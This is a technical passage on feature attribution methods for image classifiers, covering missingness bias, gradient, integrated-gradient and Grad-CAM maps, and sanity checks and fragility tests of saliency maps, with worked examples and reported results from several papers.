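Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave both the fill and the classifier as they are and correct the logits. Their method, MCal, starts from a measure of how far masking shifts the labels. If p_c is the share of unmasked images that the classifier assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked images, then

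missingness bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the share of masked images the classifier assigns to each class and the share of original images it assigns to each class. It is zero when the shares are the same. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 80% of the masked versions "healthy". Using natural logs, the bias is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

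The measure is crude in two ways. If equal numbers of scans switch in each direction, the measured bias is zero, however many labels changed. And if the masks hide some of the tumours, a rise in "healthy" labels is partly a correct response to the missing evidence. To address the second problem, Sridhar and colleagues also tested masks that avoid the central patches, where tumours are most likely. The shift towards "healthy" persisted, which is better evidence of bias than the overall figure.

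To correct the shift, MCal replaces the logits z with

z′ = Wz + b

where W is a square matrix with one row per class and b is a list of one constant per class. If masking raised the "healthy" logit by 2 in every scan, b would subtract 2. The program fits W and b on masked images, with the label that the classifier gave the unmasked version as the target. This is a convex problem, so ordinary gradient descent reaches the best linear correction. Because the bias depends on how much of the image is hidden, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each of 16 masking rates, from 0 to 15/16.

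Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical data, using a ViT-B/16 for brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, and other models for text and tables. On one of the three imaging datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088. Filling the hidden pixels with the mean colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097. A transformer with its attention to the hidden patches switched off still had a bias of 0.150, a much smaller improvement than Jain and colleagues' results on ImageNet would suggest. Sridhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the architecture. Retraining the classifier on masked images worked best for the MRI scans, with a bias of 0.00067.

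The correction also made the classifier more accurate on masked MRI scans, and the classifier kept more of its original confidence when only the patches ranked highest by LIME and SHAP were visible. Part of this second gain follows from MCal's training target, which is the original label. The target stays the same even when a mask hides the whole tumour, so the correction may push the prediction back towards "tumour" when the evidence is gone. The map may then understate the tumour's importance.

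MCal has only 20 parameters to fit with four classes, but it would have 1,001,000 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest restricting W to its diagonal in such cases, which leaves 2,000 parameters. The method also needs access to the logits, and the resulting map describes the corrected classifier.

### Training the classifier on masked images

Masking should disrupt a classifier less if it was trained on many masked images. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of each training image blacked out, masking changed its predicted labels far less often, and its own LIME map now beat the other three rankings. The transformer behaved much the same with or without such training. But a retrained ResNet is a different network and may rely on different evidence, so we can't use its maps to determine what the original one used.

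*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* avoids this mismatch by building the masks into the classifier that people will use. One network produces a mask for each image, and a ResNet-18 learns to classify both the masked and the unmasked version. The fill is random noise with the same mean and spread as the image:

fill = Gaussian noise × SD(x) + mean(x)

This design costs some accuracy:

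| Data | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New model, unmasked | New model, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

If the masked and unmasked versions get the same label, the visible region was enough to produce it. If the labels differ, something outside the region probably mattered. The network that draws the mask receives the whole image, so the mask's shape could encode the class, as the positions of Carter and colleagues' selected pixels might. The paper therefore overstates the case when it describes the mask as a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier. The method also suits distinct objects better than textures or diffuse patterns, and it can't be applied to a model that is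 already trained.

Training on masked images may not work equally well at every masking rate. *OASIC* (2026), which recognises partly covered objects, paints whatever covers the object grey and chooses among several classifiers according to how much is hidden. No single classifier was best at every level of occlusion. A network trained with half of each image hidden should therefore be checked at the masking rate the occlusion test will use.

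### Checking a test for missingness bias

The bias can be measured before anyone trusts a map:

1. Take a few hundred images in which the location of the suspected region is known, and count how often the classifier gives each label.
2. Mask the images with the same fill, cell size and keep probability as in the original test, but leave the suspected region visible in all of them. Count the labels again.
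3. List the labels that gained the most.
4. Repeat step 2 with a different kind of fill, and make the attribution map again with that fill.

Suppose 200 of 500 bird photographs change label in step 2, although the bird is visible in every one. If 120 of the new labels are "maze" or "crossword puzzle", the patches probably caused those changes. If the new labels are mostly other birds, the hidden background may have contained real evidence. With only a few hundred images, a list of the new labels is more useful than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if any label appears among the masked images but not among the originals. The list is less informative when there are few classes. For example, "healthy" is a reasonable label for some scans, so a rise in it looks suspicious only because the tumour is still visible.

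The second fill should be a different kind from the first, such as inpainting after grey, because similar fills like black and dark grey share most of their faults. If hiding a region lowers the classifier's score with black but not with grey or blur, the black patch itself may be causing the drop, though blur may have left the evidence in place. If the score drops with grey but not with inpainting, the generator may have painted the object back in, so someone should check the inpainted images. Two fills can agree and both be wrong if their masks have the same outline, so at least one mask should extend well beyond the object's edges. The choice of fill also matters for gradient methods that start from a blank image, such as Integrated Gradients, and it can change which method scores best on a benchmark.

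## Computing gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps

Most gradient methods need no fill, because they don't hide pixels. They run the classifier on the unmasked image, pick the logit of one class and backpropagate from it to the pixels or to an internal layer. A basic map takes one forward and one backward pass, while RISE takes thousands of forward passes. A map for a second class takes one more backward pass. The methods differ in where they take the gradient and in what they average or multiply it with.

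### The gradient at each pixel

A colour photograph has three gradient values per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest and ignore its sign:

M(pixel) = max over the three colours of |∂S_c/∂x|

This number measures how fast the logit changes when the pixel's most influential colour value changes slightly. It can be high even if the pixel's current colour does not support the class.

A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel raises the logit. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white, but got clearer maps of ImageNet photographs from absolute values. A white ball on a dark background can have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, so the sign may depend on the lighting. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few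 extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

The gradient of the probability answers a different question from the gradient of the logit. Differentiating the softmax function gives

∂P_c/∂xᵢ = P_c · (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂xᵢ)

With two classes, this is P_c(1 − P_c) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. The map therefore shows what favours one class over the other, and it omits fur that raises the "dog" and "cat" logits equally. The factor P_c(1 − P_c) also shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, to about 0.0003 when "dog" has a probability of 99.97%. Taking the gradient of S_dog − S_cat directly avoids this shrinkage and still shows why the label is "dog" and not "cat".

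Gradient times input, which estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's value:

xᵢ · ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

Smilkov and colleagues point out that a gradient map multiplied by the image can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black is coded as zero. Many networks receive images with the average colour subtracted, so pixels of average colour vanish from the map instead. Multiplying by the image also copies its edges into the map, which makes the map look sharper even if the gradients contain no such edges.

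### SmoothGrad

Gradients can change abruptly between images that look identical. Smilkov and colleagues added noise too faint to see and found that the gradient at one pixel fluctuated strongly along the way, although the classifier gave the correct label throughout. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂S_c/∂x at x + noiseₖ

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range (about 25 to 51 levels on a 0–255 scale), which makes the copies visibly grainy. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, which take 50 backward passes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses 5–20% noise and about 50 copies.

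The average of the signed gradients approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the mean logit over all noisy versions of the image. Sarpong and Commey note that this is not true if the program takes absolute values before averaging.

The evidence for SmoothGrad was a visual inspection of 200 random images, in which Smilkov and colleagues judged its maps more coherent than plain gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that the speckle in a plain gradient map might faithfully describe the network, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

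### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a path from a starting image x′ to the actual image x. For a straight path, the value of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program:

1. Chooses a starting image, usually black.
2. Makes a series of evenly spaced blends between the starting image and the photograph.
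3. Computes the gradient at each blend and averages the results.
4. Multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the starting image.

Each value is the pixel's share of the rise in score along the path, and the shares add up to the whole rise:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = S_c(x) − S_c(x′)

Suppose the score is min(1, x) and x goes from 0 to 2. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so the plain gradient assigns x no importance. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the full rise in the score, which is 1. Gradient times input is the one-step version of this calculation. It uses an image of zeros as the starting point and takes the gradient only at the photograph.

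Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. If the values don't add up to the change in score, the program needs more steps. This checks the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the starting image was a sensible choice.

The starting image should have a score near zero and contain nothing recognisable. A black image usually meets both conditions, but pixels that are already black don't change along the path, so they receive zero attribution. Random noise avoids this problem but produces a messier map. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because imperceptible changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its "elephant" score to zero. If that were the starting image, the "elephant" map would partly reflect the microscope.

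The path also matters, but only for how the credit is divided. For the toy score A × B, the straight path from 0 splits the credit equally. If A changes first and then B, B gets all the credit, because changing A has no effect on the score while B is still 0. When each pixel contributes to the score independently, every path divides the credit the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

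### Generative starting images and paths

The image halfway along the straight path from black to the photograph is unnaturally dark. Some newer methods therefore use an image generator to produce the path. They run the generator backwards to turn the photograph into a noise image, then integrate the gradient over the partly noisy images in between. This changes both the starting image and the path, so either change could be the reason for a better map.

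Kavak and Wachinger (2026) separated the two in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, which compares fifteen methods on nine measures of faithfulness, overlap with the object and sensitivity to the chosen class. The tests covered ImageNet, pet breeds and flowers, each with a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2. They used two generators for the paths, PixelDiT and an OpenAI diffusion model, and simplified the generative method in stages. The table counts in how many of 48 tests the results improved, showed no detectable difference or got worse.

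| Change | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path but keep the starting image | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Then swap starting images between photographs | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Replace the whole generative method with a straight path from random noise | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

Swapping the starting images improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and generator, so matching each photograph to its own noise image did not help. The curved PixelDiT paths had a consistent advantage only on a measure of whether higher-ranked pixels have larger effects. Kavak and Wachinger also proved that a generator that minimized the total squared distance from noise to photographs would follow straight lines.

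Averaging straight paths from 16 random noise images worked best, ranking first on seven of the nine measures. Its mean deletion score (lower is better) was 0.090, compared with 0.136 for the better generative method and 0.264 for a black starting image. The insertion scores (higher is better) were 0.458, 0.335 and 0.277, respectively. Averaging over 16 noise images takes about 1,600 gradient computations per image, so it loses much of the speed of gradient methods. With the same amount of computation, averaging 16 random paths from one noise image did worse in 40 of 48 tests.

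The results are strong evidence against these two generators, but noise's advantage over black is harder to interpret. The deletion and insertion tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey for ImageNet, and the noise images also average to mid-grey. That match may favour noise over black, but it doesn't explain noise's advantage over the generative methods, which also start from noise. Kavak and Wachinger used only correctly classified images, whereas people often make maps to investigate errors. They also didn't test plain Grad-CAM or generators that integrate through a compressed representation of the image.

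### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at an internal layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns:

1. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one. In ResNet-50, this layer produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells from a 224-pixel image.
2. Run the classifier and store the feature maps Aᵏ, where k numbers the channels.
3. Backpropagate the class logit to that layer, which gives one gradient for every cell of every feature map.
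4. Average the gradients in each channel to get its weight. With Z cells per map, αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
6. Set negative values to zero, so that the map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
7. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, usually by blending neighbouring cells.

Suppose there are two channels with four cells each. The first has activations of 4, 0, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.5. The second has activations of 0, 2, 3 and 0 and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2, −2, −2.5 and 0, and setting the negative values to zero gives a final map of 2, 0, 0 and 0. The third cell is zero because the second channel's evidence against the class outweighs the first channel's evidence for it.

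Each value in a Grad-CAM map measures how active a cell is, with each channel weighted by how strongly its activity raises the logit on average across its positions. This averaging discards information about where in the channel the logit was sensitive, so Grad-CAM can mark regions that the network did not use.

At the last layer of ResNet-50 the averaging discards nothing. That network averages each feature map to one number and applies a weight wₖ for each class:

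S_c = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell, so αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Selvaraju and colleagues use this derivation to show that Grad-CAM weights the channels as CAM does in such networks. Before step 6, the cells add up to the logit minus the constant b, so the map divides that amount exactly among the 49 cells. It doesn't divide it exactly among pixels, because each cell also depends on parts of the image outside its own block. VGG16 has further layers between its feature maps and the logits, so its gradients can vary from cell to cell.

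### Layer, sign and target

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their choices by drawing boxes from the maps and comparing them with boxes around ImageNet objects. The standard version had an error of 59.65%. Keeping the negative values raised it to 74.98%. Using absolute gradients lowered it to 58.19%, although those maps looked slightly worse. The test measures how well a map locates the labelled object, so it can't show which version is most faithful. The negative values may matter to someone investigating a classifier's error, since they can show evidence for competing classes. Reversing the sign of the gradients before step 4 produces a map of these values.

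An earlier layer usually has a finer grid but responds to simpler patterns. In VGG16 and AlexNet, the maps located the object less well as the layer got earlier. Grad-CAM at the last layer, with a 14 × 14 grid, still missed the thin frames of bicycles. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where the network reduced the dimensions of its feature maps. A map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its layer.

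The target can be any output with a gradient, including an answer to a question. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marked the red lower part and the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap. Guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in one picture. It passes only positive gradients back through active units, which produces sharp outlines but loses most of the information about the class.

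A class-specific map doesn't show whether the class scored well. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat-and-dog picture imperceptibly until VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still found the dog and the cat. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a clear map of the dog doesn't explain the label "airliner", which needs its own map. The class score should accompany any map, because rescaling the colours hides how strong the evidence was.

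### Turning patch tokens into a grid

A vision transformer has no final convolutional layer, but its tokens correspond to places in the image. ViT-B/16 represents a photograph as 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. To apply Grad-CAM, a program drops the token that gathers information about the whole image and arranges the other 196 in a 14 × 14 grid. The 768 numbers in each token then serve as channels, and steps 3 to 7 work as before.

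The usual choice of the last layer fails if the classifier reads only the extra token, because the patch tokens that leave the final block don't affect the logit and their gradients are all zero. The program has to use patch tokens from before the last attention step, which can still pass information to the extra token. Transformers that average their patch tokens at the end don't have this problem. Token values can also be negative, unlike feature maps that have passed through a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero). A negative activation with a negative weight therefore contributes a positive value to the map.

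Attention rollout is an alternative that uses attention weights, but it gives the same map for every class because its formula contains no class score. It multiplies the matrices (A + I)/2 across layers, where A is a layer's matrix of attention weights and I stands for the direct connection that carries each token forward. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

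### Agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues measured each method's rank correlation with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from the first two. CAM reached 0.208, and c-MWP, another method based on a backward pass, reached 0.220.

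These correlations are all low. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, Grad-CAM's rank correlation of 0.254 means that its map and the occlusion map agree about 59% of the time on which of two random patches matters more. Guided backpropagation would agree about 56% of the time, and an unrelated map 50%. Grad-CAM did better than the alternatives, but it would often be wrong as a predictor of how an occlusion map ranks patches.

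The comparison itself may cause part of the disagreement. Grad-CAM sets many cells to zero, which ties them, while occlusion ranks them. Occlusion maps also change with patch size, so even two occlusion maps made with different patches would not agree perfectly. However, the five methods did not include a trivial control, such as a blob at the centre, which might also correlate with occlusion.

Kavak and Wachinger tested Guided Grad-CAM only on ResNet-50, and their results give a further reason for caution about it. The highest point on its map fell on the object in 91% of images, more often than for any other method. But its maps for the correct class and a random other class had a similarity of 0.86, where 1 means identical. When they replaced random sets of colour values with the average colour, the fall in score had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the total importance Guided Grad-CAM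 had assigned to those values.

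## Where gradient maps mark the wrong region

Grad-CAM gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, the map's average gradient. Suppose a layer has one feature map with two cells, both with an activation of 2, and the final layer uses only the left cell, with a weight of 1. The logit is 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so Grad-CAM's map is [1, 1], which marks the right cell as strongly as the left even though the right cell doesn't affect the logit.

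Averaging can also get the direction of an effect wrong. If the final layer gives the cells weights of 3 and −1, the average is 1 and the map is [2, 2], although activity in the right cell lowers the logit. With weights of 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the map is blank.

### Multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient. At cell (i, j), the HiResCAM map is

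max(0, Σₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ · ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

In the first example, this gives [2 × 1, 2 × 0] = [2, 0]. This is gradient times input, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels.

If a network passes the last convolutional layer's feature maps straight to one fully connected layer, HiResCAM is guaranteed to mark every cell that raises the logit and no others. In such a network, the logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations, and the logit's gradient with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. Before HiResCAM sets negative values to zero, each cell therefore holds its contribution to the logit, and the cells add up to the logit minus the constant.

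HiResCAM's guarantee gives it an advantage over Grad-CAM in only a few networks. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each of their last feature maps before the final layer, so every cell of a feature map has the same gradient and the two methods produce identical maps there. VGG16 has several layers after its last convolution, so neither method has a guarantee for it. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. They knew of no gradient method with such a guarantee for every architecture.

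The distance between HiResCAM's maps and the cells' true contributions to the logit was zero for every class. This was guaranteed because HiResCAM computes those contributions, so the survey is more informative. Workers compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet-34 variant and judged which highlight was bigger and which was more focused on the object. For most classes, they chose Grad-CAM's highlight as both bigger and more focused. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the objects' outlines slightly better, by 31.8% to 29.1%.

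In chest CT scans, the extra spread in Grad-CAM maps could lead a doctor who saw only those maps to conclude that a network was using the wrong organ. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are selected examples from one network.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the flaw on networks with a known blind spot. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network, which has one convolutional layer with V filters, a pooling layer and a linear layer. The weights that connect the bottom half of the feature maps to the output are zero, and the rest are random with standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least

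((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the feature maps, h′ × w′ is their size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values under the cell. The bound is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the half that does not affect the output.

In a random network, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is positive only because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. So the theorem shows that Grad-CAM can mark the unseen half, but not that it will do so in a trained network.

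Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network similar to VGG16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells, and they fixed at zero all the weights applied to the bottom nine rows. Each convolution combines neighbouring cells, so the top five rows still depend on some pixels further down, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The correct label was still among the network's top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

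They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. Each picture in one set joins two ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other set. The table gives the map's size in the blind strip, which should be zero, as a percentage of its overall size. Size here means the square root of the sum of squared values.

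| Method | How it weights a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with active cells counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image when the feature map masks it | 19.9 | 18.5 |
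| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Optimised to raise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A map that was equally bright everywhere would score 49, so Grad-CAM favours the visible part and Eigen-CAM does not. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and instead run the classifier again for each feature map. They still give each map a single weight, and they mark the blind strip almost as much as Grad-CAM does, so the fault lies in the single weight rather than the gradients. The pictures are a hard case because an animal of the right class in the blind strip activates exactly the feature maps that count towards the label.

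A blank area in a HiResCAM map does not show that the network ignored the pixels there. HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% was inaccessible to the network. The network could use the remaining 37%, but it did so through cells higher up, and HiResCAM marks the contribution at the position of those cells.

### Gradients that mark where the evidence could have been

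The gradient at each pixel involves no averaging over a feature map, but it can mark regions where the evidence appears only in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) demonstrated this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

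A ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the square changed almost none of their predicted labels, yet the gradients highlighted the square as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks the square because a digit appears in that position in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit but not the square.

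A toy score shows how this can happen. Suppose evidence can appear in any of five places, and the score is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. In one image the third value is 1 and the rest are 0. All the evidence is in the third place, but the gradient is 1 in all five, because a small increase in any of them would raise the score equally. (Multiplying by the input would fix this example, since the empty places are zero. In BlockMNIST the other block contains a white pattern, so the product need not vanish there.)

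Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. On a simplified version of their data, there is such a network that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin, and its gradient has the same size everywhere evidence can appear and is zero everywhere else. Its gradient map shows which places the network uses across the whole dataset, but not which of them contain evidence in a particular image.

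The gradient is calculated correctly in these cases. The score is sensitive to small changes in the second block, but this does not mean that the block's current content produced the label.

Grad-CAM can behave similarly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to rely on a marker added to its training images. In 92% of test images without the marker, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at the marker's usual position, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. The textbook considers this an advantage of Grad-CAM, because the map reveals the network's reliance on the marker even when the marker is missing. But a viewer who saw only one such map might look for evidence in a patch that contains none.

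To find out whether leakage matters in ordinary photographs, where nobody knows which pixels carry the evidence, Shah and colleagues devised a measure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients.
2. Keep only the top k% of pixels in every training and test image, black out the rest and train a new network on the result.
3. Do the same with the bottom k%.
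4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

If large gradients mark informative pixels, the difference should be positive. It was positive for a fully connected network trained on house numbers, but close to the result of a random ranking for one trained on pictures of clothing. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

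DiffROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, but the original network may not have used the same information. The positions of those pixels may also reveal the class, as in Carter and colleagues' retraining test, and the top-ranked pixels may reveal more or less this way than the bottom-ranked ones. The negative values therefore give more reason to distrust a ranking by gradient size than to conclude that the networks relied on the lowest-ranked pixels. BlockMNIST is better evidence because we know where the information is in its images.

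Leakage largely disappeared in networks trained on images altered to cause errors (adversarial training). Their gradients highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST, and their DiffROAR values were positive on all four datasets. But their clean maps can't explain the ordinary network's decisions, and neither can a ResNet retrained on masked images.

### Randomising the weights

A map that describes what a network has learned should change if the learning is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output, and comparing the maps before and after. A second test compared the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

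Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, even after every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from those maps, failed too. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a classifier.

When integrated gradients and gradient times input were applied to a picture of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the values had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradients by the image, which copies the bird into the map whatever the gradients are. People who look only at the brightness of such a map could mistake a random network's map for a trained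 one's.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure used to compare the maps. By structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the patterns in small patches, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Passing is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong place, as Grad-CAM's maps of the blind strip do.

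Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results of the sanity checks depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained network and one with random weights may both outline it even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an outline of everything in the picture.

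In one test, each image combines two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always comes from the first group of classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the example shown, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both objects for a random network and for one without the extra training. By this standard, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass.

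This is hard to reconcile with the view that guided backpropagation is merely an edge detector, although the evidence is only a few pictures. It may also be an easy case, because the network had learned to ignore baboons altogether. In Selvaraju and colleagues' picture of a cat and a dog, by contrast, the network could recognize both classes, and guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for each.

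Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have a different objection, which is that the test rewards noise. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also close to zero and they pass easily. Plain gradients are speckled, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

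Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still respond to the same features. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry information past the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, so the maps should have stayed partly similar.

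The ranking reversed in an occlusion test. When the researchers replaced patches of the image with blurred content in each map's order of importance, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomisation test, and blurred patches have the same problems as any other fill. Still, their argument about noise is mathematical and does not depend on their connection to LRP or the choice of fill.

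The test is therefore more useful for rejecting a map than for ranking methods. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), Eigen-CAM's maps had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals even after randomisation had left the network unable to classify anything. The correlation was 0.920 for LayerCAM, 0.683 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.487 for XGrad-CAM. The paper concludes that Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM depend largely on the structure of the image and not on what the network learned. This may be too strong for Eigen-CAM, which never uses the class score. Randomising the weights above its layer cannot affect its maps, but the feature maps it summarises may still be learned. The result does rule out using Eigen-CAM to explain why the network chose one label over another.

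A related check, which needs no random weights, is to compare a method's maps for different classes. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods based on feature maps produce nearly identical maps for different classes. This can happen with two similar breeds of dog because they probably have high weights for many of the same feature maps. The shared map may be correct for both breeds, but it can't explain why the classifier chose one over the other. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, points to methods such as Finer-CAM, which map what distinguishes a class from its closest alternatives.

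### Maps that change when the image does not

The map for a photograph can also change drastically when the photograph itself appears unchanged. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the small change δ to an image x that alters its map I the most:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted label

where D measures the difference between the maps. They tried three versions of D. One lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre as far as possible, and the third concentrates the map in a region chosen in advance. The search takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases D fastest.

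The attacks worked against plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) on 512 ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10. In the examples, the attacks changed no colour value by more than 8 levels and left the label the same, but moved the highlights from the object to unrelated parts of the picture.

A gradient can jump where the score barely changes. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values, max(x₁, x₂). At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), so all the importance goes to the first pixel. At (0.99, 1.00) the score is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the importance goes to the second. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient, and a tiny change to an image can move it from one piece to another.

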